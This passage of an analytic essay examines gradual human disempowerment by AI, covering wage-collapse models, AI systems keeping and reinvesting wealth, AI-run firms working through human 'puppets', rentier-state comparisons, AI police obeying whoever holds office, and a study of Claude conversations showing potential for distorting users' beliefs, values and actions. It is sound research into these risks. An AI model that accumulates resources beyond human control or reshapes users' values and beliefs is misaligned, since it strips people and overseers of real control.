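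Children and retired people are supported without working, so being needed isn't the only reason people are looked after. But their working relatives and fellow citizens pay for most of that support and can insist that it continues. Nobody knows how institutions would treat people if they didn't need any of them, so the second claim is plausible but untested.

### How people could drop out

The process starts with competition, since a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures in the same direction. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing, whereas a new employee may need years of training. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for workers but not for AI systems. Once people expect AI to take over a trade, fewer learn it, which gives firms even more reason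 to use AI.

As firms need fewer workers, a smaller share of the economy's income goes to wages. Unless the state redistributes money, households then have less to spend. Household spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States, so a fall in it would greatly change whom firms produce for. Meanwhile, AI systems make more of the remaining decisions, such as what a firm invests in and which products a shopper sees. In the end, nearly all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as vast computing centres running calculations that no human understands or wants. Each step could be reasonable, as Sienicki and Sienicki say of delegation in general, even if the steps together weaken people's ability to object.

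Firms could stay in business even if people had no wages to spend, because firms also sell to each other. A mine can sell copper to a chip maker, which sells chips to a data centre, which sells planning software to the mine. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term "breakaway" for the point at which investment can sustain itself without any saving by workers.

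*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy in which AI makes decisions independently of human preferences, perhaps by acquiring legal personhood or by working through human "puppets". The human economy's share then gradually vanishes. The paper reaches this result only after dropping its earlier assumption that human-owned companies administer the income from AI. If people controlled that income, the economy could still produce what they asked for, even if AI did all the work.

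### A larger amount and a smaller share

Suppose an economy's yearly output grows from 100 to 1,000, while the share of spending that humans direct falls from 90% to 20%. Humans used to direct 0.9 × 100 = 90 and now direct 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. If the population and the prices of ordinary goods haven't changed, the average person can buy more than twice as much as before. But the spending that AI systems direct has grown from 10 to 800. This is relative disempowerment, and it would not show up in measures of living standards.

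Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. If humans and AI systems all spend the same fraction of their budgets on land, the share humans can afford falls from 90% to 20%. They lose over three-quarters of their land even though their spending has more than doubled. The same would apply to anything else in fixed supply, so a shrinking share can eventually make people worse off in absolute terms too.

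David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that people might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling, until land or power became scarce. He imagines a family living happily on an acre of land until the government or others in the economy come to see this as a decadent use of space and energy.

The people in the numerical example have clearly lost influence over what the economy produces. Whether they are disenfranchised depends on what else they control, since a parliament that could tax and regulate AI-run firms might still steer much of the other 800. They aren't incapacitated as long as 200 buys them a decent life, including somewhere to live. The figures don't show whether anyone dominates them, because that depends on where their money comes from. A company dominates them if they rely on a monthly payment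 that it can stop at will, even if it never misses one, but perhaps nobody does if their money comes from property that independent courts protect.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

Pay might not fall until late, and then fall quickly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal. As technology improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking. Production needs every kind of task, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can contribute.

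Automation then has two opposite effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do, but it also pushes more workers into those tasks. Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Labour stays scarce, and therefore well paid, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

The right-hand side is 1 when machines can do half of all tasks, 9 when they can do 90%, and 99 when they can do 99%. The economy therefore has to accumulate capital faster and faster to keep labour scarce. If it doesn't, some people do work that machines could also do, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

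Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, two of which end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. The ratio of capital to labour starts at 4.6. Without further investment, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do about 82% of tasks. The starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units, which falls to 0.5 when labour is no longer scarce.

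| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

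People could also decide to reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

A collapse in wages would not necessarily make people poor. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse and the economy then settles into growth of 18% a year. The model has a single representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so it gets richer despite its lower wages. Real households own very different amounts of capital, and many own almost none, so the effect of a wage collapse on a household would depend on how much it owns.

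### Gradual and sudden replacement

How abruptly people lose their jobs may depend on whether AI joins their firms or competes with them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper dated 31 October, models firms that consist of people, copies of an AI system, or both. Workers of either kind differ in competence, meaning their skill at tasks, and in coordination, which determines how well a firm's output holds up as the firm grows.

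If mixed firms are the most productive, people lose their jobs gradually. In one example, AI's coordination skill stays just below that of the best human coordinators. As AI's task skill rises from 3 to 3.4, a mixed firm smoothly reduces its human specialists from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker).

If mixing people with AI works worse than keeping them apart, human-only and AI-only firms exist side by side until the AI-only firms become cheaper. In the paper's example, all twelve specialists have jobs until AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them.

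The tipping point in the second case comes from a comparison of costs. Let h be what each person produces in the best human-only firm and w the lowest wage people will accept. Let a be what each AI copy produces in the best AI-only firm and r the cost of running a copy. Everyone has a job if

h/w > a/r,

and nobody does if a/r is larger. Suppose h = 12, w = 3 and r = 2, so that people produce 4 units for each unit of cost. If an AI copy produces 7.9 units, its figure is 3.95 and everyone works. If an upgrade raises its output to 8.1, its figure is 4.05 and every human-only firm closes. An improvement of less than 3% has put everyone out of work.

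The cliff is so steep partly because the result assumes that all people are equally capable and that firms can copy AI without limit at a constant cost. It also applies only where AI-only firms already operate. Real workers differ in ability, so their employers would probably not all fail at once. Imas and colleagues stress that their results are not forecasts, and they describe the labour market's response to AI so far as muted, though some of the evidence predates AI agents. They find the sharpest disruption among online freelancers, who have the least need to coordinate with others.

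Steady employment would be poor evidence that people's position was secure. If displacement is sudden, everybody has a job until the threshold is reached, though wages fall beforehand towards the lowest that people will accept. When jobs disappear gradually, workers have some warning and can strike while firms still need them.

### Whether owning capital is enough

Wiblin presented Duvenaud with an obvious objection, that if humans own all the AI systems, the profits will go to humans, who will be richer and in a sense more powerful than ever.

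*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) compares people who own capital in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries they were at best a minor force. Their capital was land, while the new wealth came from factories and railways. They would have found it hard to buy a share of the whole economy, because most of the growth came from new firms, many of which started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Someone with an index fund today similarly misses most start-ups. Landlords also couldn't charge factory owners the full value of using the land, because they didn't know what a factory would earn. They could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus in rent because they knew roughly what a field would yield.

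Millidge thinks AI systems could build up their own wealth in the same way. If the systems kept and reinvested 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners would hold 0.99ⁿ of the total after n rounds, or about 37% after 100 rounds and 10% after 230. Millidge suspects that existing owners capture less than half of new value, which would leave them with under 1% after seven rounds. He expects people to live much better than today while this happens.

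The calculation assumes that wealth only ever moves one way. If AI-run firms pay taxes or buy things from people, some of it comes back. Suppose that in each round people lose 1% of their share s but recover 4% of the AI systems' share. Their share then settles where the two flows are equal:

0.01s = 0.04(1 − s), so s = 0.8.

People would keep 80% indefinitely, provided they could still collect the 4%. Collecting it takes political power as well as property. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers companies run by AI, also relies on people still being able to vote and regulate AI.

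The parallel with the aristocracy is also inexact, because landowners lost ground to the industrialists who owned steam engines, not to the engines themselves. If AI systems likewise remain property, people who own the wrong kind of capital will lose out to other people. That could be terrible for most individuals, but humanity as a whole would still own everything. Millidge's conclusion about humanity therefore holds only if AI systems can keep what they earn. He recommends preventing this by not allowing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own expenses.

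In the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's essay, one reader objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that most of the old landowning class is gone. Both could be right, since a family can stay rich while its class loses control of the country, which would be relative disempowerment.

A more serious objection in the same discussion was that AI systems might be both competitive and loyal to their owners. Owners would then know as much as their rivals, and their firms' managers would work wholeheartedly for them. The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to a related argument that everyone will get about equally good investment advice from AI and so earn the same return. Today's shares of wealth would then persist. Humans would keep their capital, but someone who started with none could never catch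 up.

Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't collect a small rent forever. But he doubts their property rights would be safe if they neither produced nor decided anything in an economy perhaps thousands of times larger than today's.

Even secure ownership might bring income without much control. Suppose every household in the town owns an equal share of the food depot through a fund that an AI system manages, and receives dividends every month. If the residents can't tell which of the depot's costs are necessary, and can't replace the manager without risking their food supply, they are hardly closer to moving the road. Millidge notes that investors already have little control over the firms they own beyond preventing the worst abuses, and he expects AI managers to leave them with even less. Dividends can protect people from incapacitation, but much less from disenfranchisement.

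### Slow organisations

Firms may adopt AI more slowly than competition seems to require. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that advanced AI is a transformative technology, but that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, which a war or a chip shortage could prevent.

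Slow adoption could prevent a wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, rather than just delay it, if the speed of automation is read as the speed at which firms hand tasks to machines. With the values in their simulations, wages keep growing as long as firms automate less than about 18% of the remaining tasks each year. But this holds only if some tasks always remain beyond machines. If machines can eventually do every task and firms eventually let them, slow adoption only delays the collapse.

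New firms could also avoid the bottleneck, because they have no old habits to change. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other start-ups of the same age. If such firms took over whole markets, the economy could change quickly even if most existing organisations barely changed. The new firms would still need licences, suppliers and customers who trusted them, so Kapoor and colleagues could still be right about the overall pace.

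Extra time would be valuable in any case. If firms still needed workers for another twenty years, people could use their votes and strikes during that time to spread ownership of capital or secure rights over AI-run firms. They might also do nothing, because slow change is easy to get used to.

### When nobody has to work

Many people would gladly give up their jobs if they could keep their income. Retired people do this without becoming powerless, though they live among others whose work is still needed. Two versions of the town illustrate what else would have to go wrong for people to become powerless. In both, AI does all the work and every household has the same comfortable income.

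In the first version, households own land and shares that no company or official can take away at will. They can make the depot move the road if they accept a smaller dividend, and they can replace its managers without going hungry. These people have changed how they live, and they may be freer than their parents were. In the second version, their income is an allowance from the company that runs the depot, and the company dominates them because no one can force it to do anything. If AI systems run the company and people everywhere are in the same position, humanity is also disenfranchised. If rising land prices later leave the allowance too small to live on, the residents will be incapacitated as well.

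A survey of jobs, incomes and free time would find no difference between the two towns until land prices rose. Figures on who directs spending could also mislead. People who direct only 20% of it might still shape the economy if they can tax and regulate the rest, while people who nominally direct 90% may decide as little as company directors who would lose too much by ignoring their AI's advice.

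The first town's advantages depend on courts that uphold property rights and officials who enforce decisions against powerful firms. States have provided both while depending on their citizens' work and taxes, but in either town the state would no longer need its citizens' work.

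## Displacement from the state

A state that no longer needed its citizens' work would have one less reason to treat them well, though it might still do so. Governments built public schools partly to get skilled workers, and extended political rights partly to get motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence on citizens does more than elections to keep states responsive.

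### Taxes, soldiers and judges

Most governments live largely on what their people earn and spend, so they lose money when people are too sick or too badly educated to work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can collect from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

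Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of all income, as they roughly do in the United States. It falls to 18% when they receive 20%, and to 5% when they receive 5%. In that last case, the government would need another source of revenue, most likely taxes on AI firms. Parliament could still have the right to approve every budget, but citizens could no longer make the government much poorer by withholding their work or their money.

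Governments also need soldiers and police, who come from the population. A government that harms the population too badly therefore risks a coup, or its forces may stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers can also refuse orders. This check often fails. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against the protesters and other units went in, but the government still had to find units that would obey. With autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, a government would need far fewer willing people and might break up a protest before it formed. Engineers could build systems that refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened conscript would, but much would depend on who could reprogram them. People might keep the legal right to assemble, but a government that could safely ignore protests would have little reason to respond to them.

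Law depends on people as well, because officials and judges decide what general rules mean in particular cases. A clerk can give a late applicant another week, and a judge can read a harsh statute narrowly. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. The law could become too complicated for anyone to deal with unaided. Citizens' right to appeal would offer little protection if another copy of the same system heard the appeal.

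Officials have often used their discretion to act on prejudice, and many people already can't afford the lawyer they need to use the law. An AI adviser might help a tenant win a case that she would otherwise never have brought. The state could therefore become fairer in its everyday dealings even as its leaders faced fewer obstacles. Kulveit and colleagues think such a state might well have less crime, less petty corruption and better services.

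States have strong reasons to replace people with AI. AI may be cheaper than officials, and a country that relies on people for defence and planning may fall behind its rivals. Rulers may also prefer AI systems, if they can control them, because these systems don't build up their own followings or disobey on grounds of conscience. The possibility of such resistance is a check on rulers, and citizens would lose it.

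### Oil and democracy

Some states already need little tax from their people because they fund themselves with oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states. On the usual definition, foreigners pay the revenue directly to the state, and only a few people work to generate it.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted how democratic a state was five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10 (most democratic). He controlled for income, the earlier score, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the year. An increase of one standard deviation in reliance on oil was associated with a fall of 0.49 points. Fuel exports made up about 45% of GDP in Angola and Kuwait, and in the model, reliance on that scale lowers a country's score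 by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm goods did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings less money directly to the state.

Ross also looked for reasons for this pattern. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and including these taxes in the model reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17%, so taxation may explain part of the pattern, but probably not most of it. The effect of taxation also faded within two or three years. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, which is consistent with oil revenue funding repression, but they did not have more soldiers. The political scientist John Waterbury doubts the tax explanation for the Middle East, where he finds that heavy taxes led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

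Oil states may also differ from other states in ways that nobody has measured. Researchers often account for this with fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline so that only changes within a country count. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects.

Haber and Menaldo made this problem their main objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using fixed effects on data going back to 1800, they found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy. They also traced 53 resource-reliant states over time and concluded that resources had helped or not affected 45 of them and might have harmed the other eight.

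Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Most of the years since 1800 provide little evidence about oil's effect, since only four countries produced a significant amount even in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as countries with it, or five times as often if only larger producers count as oil countries. The post-1980 effect remains in models with fixed effects. Andersen and Ross also object to the count of 53 states. Most of those states became more democratic, but states without oil moved further in the same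 years, so oil may still have held the others back.

The dispute continues. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and several time-series methods, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person. The evidence moderately supports the fairly narrow claim that oil money controlled by the government has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980. It gives much less reason to expect an established democracy to fail.

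Norway is the best-known example. Its fuel exports were 13% of GDP in 1995, a larger share than Iran's in 1983, yet Ross notes that oil has had no discernible antidemocratic effect there, or in Britain or the United States. In his model, oil also does less harm in richer countries. If a country of 20 million people started exporting $10 billion of oil a year, its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if its income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks why Norway and Botswana prospered when many other resource-rich countries did badly. Having free elections and independent courts long before it had oil probably helped Norway stay democratic.

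### From oil to AI

Norway was already a rich democracy when it began to receive oil revenue. Today's rich democracies would be in a similar position when they began to receive AI revenue, which is a reason for hope. But Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and courts, because oil replaces them only as a source of revenue. AI could also replace them as soldiers, officials and judges, and the experience of oil states doesn't show what would happen then.

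The Gulf monarchies are a more worrying comparison. Many citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are well off but have very little say in how their countries are run, which makes these states more relevant to a future in which people are comfortable but powerless. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of the two countries live in abject poverty, but this is wrong.

It also matters who receives the money. If AI companies kept most of the profits, as the oil companies did before the 1970s, governments might still need ordinary taxpayers, or might run short of money. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational technology firms already move profits to countries with low taxes. Unlike oilfields, AI firms could move abroad, so a government that got half its revenue from three of them would have to worry about keeping them, and the firms could gain the influence that taxpayers had lost.

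Richer countries tend to be more democratic. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues that growth promotes democracy through what usually comes with it, such as education and skilled workers who can bargain with elites. He argues that wealth alone is not enough, since it did not make Kuwait or Libya model democracies. AI could make many countries richer, which might help democracy, but growth from automation could also raise incomes while reducing workers' bargaining power.

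### When the state pays everyone

If AI takes people's wages, the state could tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may only move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would lose economic influence over the government while it gained more over them.

Suppose the state pays each household 3,000 a month and most households have no other income. A teacher who organises a protest has to consider that the government could stop the payment her family lives on, even if no official has threatened to. If officials could stop it at will, they would dominate her, just as the company dominates the town's residents by paying their allowance. A legal right to the money would protect her only as long as the government had to obey the courts.

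Other remedies could have similar side effects. Regulating AI-made films and news to protect people from manipulation would give the state power over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state would also give more control to anyone who could manipulate them.

Problems can also spread without any remedy going wrong. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence legislation and public attitudes. AI firms could do the same to get their taxes cut. The state would then have less to pay households, and households would have less to spend on newspapers, unions and campaigns that might get the taxes restored. This would only require each firm to want lower taxes.

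The same connections can also work in people's favour. Governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising, and public attitudes to smoking changed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that these connections are neutral in themselves. Their case for decline therefore also depends on the claim that economies, states and cultures would all face pressure to replace people at about the same time, so none would be well placed to correct the others.

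### Whether the vote is enough

*How to Count AIs* responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could ban AI from critical sectors, let AI-run companies grow only as they proved trustworthy, or require developers to train systems in different ways so that the systems don't all share the same goals. They could also tax AI-run companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs.

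Voters could do all this as long as the government carried out their decisions, including by leaving office when it lost an election. A defeated government may leave because its members believe in the rules, or because it expects soldiers and officials to stop obeying it and crowds to fill the streets, which is the kind of latent team that Lovett describes. The vote therefore depends on some of the checks it is supposed to replace, because if AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials and obeyed whoever was in office, a defeated government could stay with hardly anyone's help.

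Engineers could perhaps build a substitute by making the systems obey only the certified winner of an election and requiring several independent bodies to approve any change to that rule. This could be safer than relying on human soldiers. But people would have to set it up while they could still make a government accept it, so having the vote today is much better evidence that they can act now than that they will be able to in thirty years.

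### Losing the ability to govern

Elections could also lose their effect on policy even if every defeated leader leaves office. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that this could happen because governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow, hidden dangers. AI systems that select information for the attention it attracts would make this tendency worse. For example, a ministry might keep moving its flood experts from planning to emergency relief until it had nobody left who could judge an AI system's plan for managing rivers. Ministers would still sign the plan, but the system would keep applying whatever priorities its designers had given it years before.

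Sahoo models the ability of institutions to challenge AI recommendations. Let C be this ability, D the share of decisions that people have delegated, and U a number that is 1 in years when the ability goes unused and 0 otherwise. Then

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U).

In Sahoo's simulations, a government that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17% of its remaining ability each year and has about 6% left after 15 years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 40 to 50 if the rates of decline are lower. Formal procedures for challenging decisions only delay this point in the simulations. Sahoo therefore recommends protecting the budgets of institutions that work on prevention, and reserving some important decisions for people so that they keep in practice.

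The mechanism is plausible, since people tend to get worse at things they stop doing, but the numbers deserve little weight. As written, the equation has no term for rebuilding ability, so ability can never rise and permanent decline is largely assumed. The rates come partly from studies of outsourcing in other settings, such as prisons and defence. Sahoo checks the model against US federal spending and puts prevention at $150 billion in 2007, or 86% of the total. Federal spending that year was well over $2 trillion, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

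### Taxing AI early

Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. They favour a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Many AI companies already charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer lives, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too.

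The cloud company running the model would check the AI company's token counts. If it couldn't verify them, it would apply a standard rate for that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model had produced its output. Irwin and colleagues admit that the two easier methods don't work yet. A firm could also avoid the tax by running its own copy of a model. The countries with the leading AI companies might retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over European digital services taxes.

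A token tax could replace some of the lost revenue and might slow automation a little by making AI more expensive. It's less clear that it would preserve the state's incentives, because a state that depended on token taxes would depend on AI for its revenue. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so the state would gain when people had money to spend on AI services, but it would gain nothing overall if it had given them that money. A household that received 3,000 from the state and spent 300 of it on AI would return only 30 in tax. Sales between businesses would be exempt, so a mine, a chip maker and a data centre that sold only to one another would pay nothing.

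Irwin and colleagues design the tax for a period in which people are still the main consumers, and set aside the more extreme case in which AI also does most of the consuming. The case for acting early in that period is strong because voters still influence how the money is spent. For instance, they could require the state to put some of it into funds that citizens own, so that a later government would have to break the law to take it back.

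### Revolt

People might also refuse to accept a long decline. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it down, as though people would not resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause enough conflict to change the course of its development before it arrives, which the paper calls a "social singularity". Disempowerment might therefore proceed gradually for years before a revolt interrupted it.

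This makes a smooth decline less likely and suggests that outcomes will differ between countries. The European Union might protect workers better than the United States, for example, while the Chinese government might control both AI and public debate more tightly. If some countries kept their citizens in control, the decline would not be global, at least until competition between states put pressure on those countries too.

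But revolts often fail, and the paper acknowledges that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. The machine breakers had little lasting effect, even though the government needed human soldiers to stop them. People who rebelled after AI had replaced most soldiers would be in a much weaker position. A failed revolt could also speed up the decline if it frightened the government into automating its police. Upheaval therefore seems most likely to prevent disempowerment if it comes early. Early unrest may also lead to new laws without the overthrow of a government.

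### Using AI without losing control

The amount of work that AI does for a state is a poor guide to whether citizens still control the state. AI could do 95% of the work of government in two countries with the same constitution, regular elections and a right of appeal, yet votes and appeals could have different effects in each.

| What citizens do | The state uses AI | Citizens have lost control |
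|---|---|---|
| Vote the government out | Police and payment systems stop obeying the old government, and it can't change this alone | The systems obey whoever is in office |
| Protest against a policy | Their income is safe, because courts can enforce their right to it | Officials can stop their income at will |
| Appeal against a decision | A court that can follow the reasons may reverse it, and the systems comply | Nobody outside the system can follow the reasons |
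| Vote to replace an AI system | Staff or another system can take over | Essential services would collapse |

A real state could fall between the two columns. The election matters most, because citizens who can remove a government have a chance of repairing the rest. But if no government could replace the AI systems, electing new ministers, even honest ones, might not give citizens back control of the state.

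The clearest evidence that citizens control the state would be a case in which they reversed an important decision that both the government and its AI systems had favoured. A long period without such reversals is harder to interpret, because citizens may have had nothing to object to, or they may have formed their opinions with advice from the same systems.

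## Delegated judgement and shaped preferences

Suppose the residents of the town never ask to move the road, because years of conversation with their AI systems have convinced them that it is in the right place. The council would win every vote it held, and nobody would complain. Even if the residents get what they want and agreed to every step along the way, whether they have lost power depends partly on how they came to want it.

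### Power over what people want

Dahl's measure compares what someone does under pressure with what she would have done anyway. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that this detects only the most visible kind of power. The owner of the food depot could outvote the residents who want to move the road, keep the question off the council's agenda, or shape the residents' beliefs and desires so that they never think of moving it. Lukes considers the last of these the most effective use of power because it leaves no conflict to notice.

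To show that this has happened, an observer needs some idea of what people would otherwise want. Critics object that this invites observers to substitute their own opinions. Lukes suggests looking at what people do when the power over them relaxes. If the residents spent six months without their AI systems and then began campaigning to move the road, that would be some evidence that the systems had shaped their wishes. If they still liked the road where it was, the systems may just have given them good reasons.

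People can also lower their hopes without anyone influencing them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that shrink to fit the available options. Adapting isn't always a loss. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has probably done well. Outside influences also shape everyone's preferences. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western view of individual freedom as central to a good life would have made no sense to many earlier cultures. So it isn't enough to show that something shaped a preference. It matters more whether the person would keep it if she knew how she had acquired it, and whether she can get a second opinion elsewhere.

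### Three ways to hand over a decision

Suppose a forty-year-old woman lets an AI adviser manage her savings. She wants to take a year off at fifty to go sailing, and to retire at sixty-five.

At first she sets both goals, the adviser explains its choices in terms she can follow, and she can move her money elsewhere within a week. This delegation takes little power from her and may add to what she can do. An article from Stanford's business school describes a test in which simulated savers acted on AI advice. Most of the simulated savers over thirty built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. About 40% of the people who had written the prompts had less than $10,000 saved.

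After some years she may no longer be able to read her own statements. She then depends on the adviser, but she still knows what she wants and can tell at fifty whether she has the money for the boat. The technology ethicist Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, describes people in this position as "enslaved masters", who choose goals but can't reach them without the machine. The term is too strong for someone who can hire a human adviser instead, but it would be more accurate if no human advisers were left.

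She hands over the most judgement when she asks the adviser what her money is for. The adviser ranks every plan by her wealth at sixty-five, so the year at sea always comes last, and she begins to think of it as childish. Each December she reviews the adviser's performance, which is very good by its own measure. She is still free to leave the adviser but no longer sees a reason to. A retired accountant who had kept all her skills could end up in the same position, so this kind of deference doesn't require dependence.

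Advisers always bring some standards of their own. In the Stanford test, 83% of the AI's answers mentioned liquidity (keeping money within easy reach), though only 6% of users had raised it. This was probably good advice, and a good human adviser would have done the same. Bringing in outside standards becomes a problem if the client has no others by which to judge the advice.

### Why consent and satisfaction are not enough

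The saver agreed to everything, but Green argues that voluntary choice is no excuse, because we would stop someone from selling himself into slavery. In making this comparison, he assumes that dependence on AI is as bad as slavery, which is what the two sides disagree about. He also doubts that people who drift into such dependence have given informed consent.

A more modest objection is that someone can agree to each step without agreeing to where the steps lead. At forty, she would have refused an adviser that told her what to want, but nobody offered her one. She accepted monthly suggestions at forty-two, automatic transfers at forty-five, and a yearly review of her goals at forty-eight. By then, she was judging what to accept partly by standards she had learned from the adviser. Her consent would count for more if she had foreseen the whole course at forty and accepted it, or if she still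 had a friend or a rival adviser who thought the year at sea was a good idea.

A satisfaction survey can't distinguish these cases, because she might give the adviser 9 out of 10 either for meeting her goals or because she had adopted its goals. A low score is no more informative, since a client who understands her investments well may find more to complain about. Surveys can still show whether people are content, which matters for how good their lives are.

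People's sense of their own power can also be wrong. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) base the claim in their title on ethnographic data from 51 daily chatbot users. Perceived gains can differ from real ones. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a disc game with AI help and then alone. They rated their success in the unassisted round higher than people who had never had help rated theirs, but they did not reliably play better.

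### Patterns in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how this happens in ordinary use. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Its two lead authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

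They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for each:

- Reality distortion: Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against him.
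- Value judgement distortion: a user asks Claude who is in the right in a quarrel with her partner, and accepts the verdict.
- Action distortion: a user lets Claude write the message that ends a relationship, and sends it unchanged.

They also recorded four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability.

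Language models did the classifying. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each category. When the researchers compared its grades with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. The initial filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that it should have kept. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

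| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and each of the four conditions was associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

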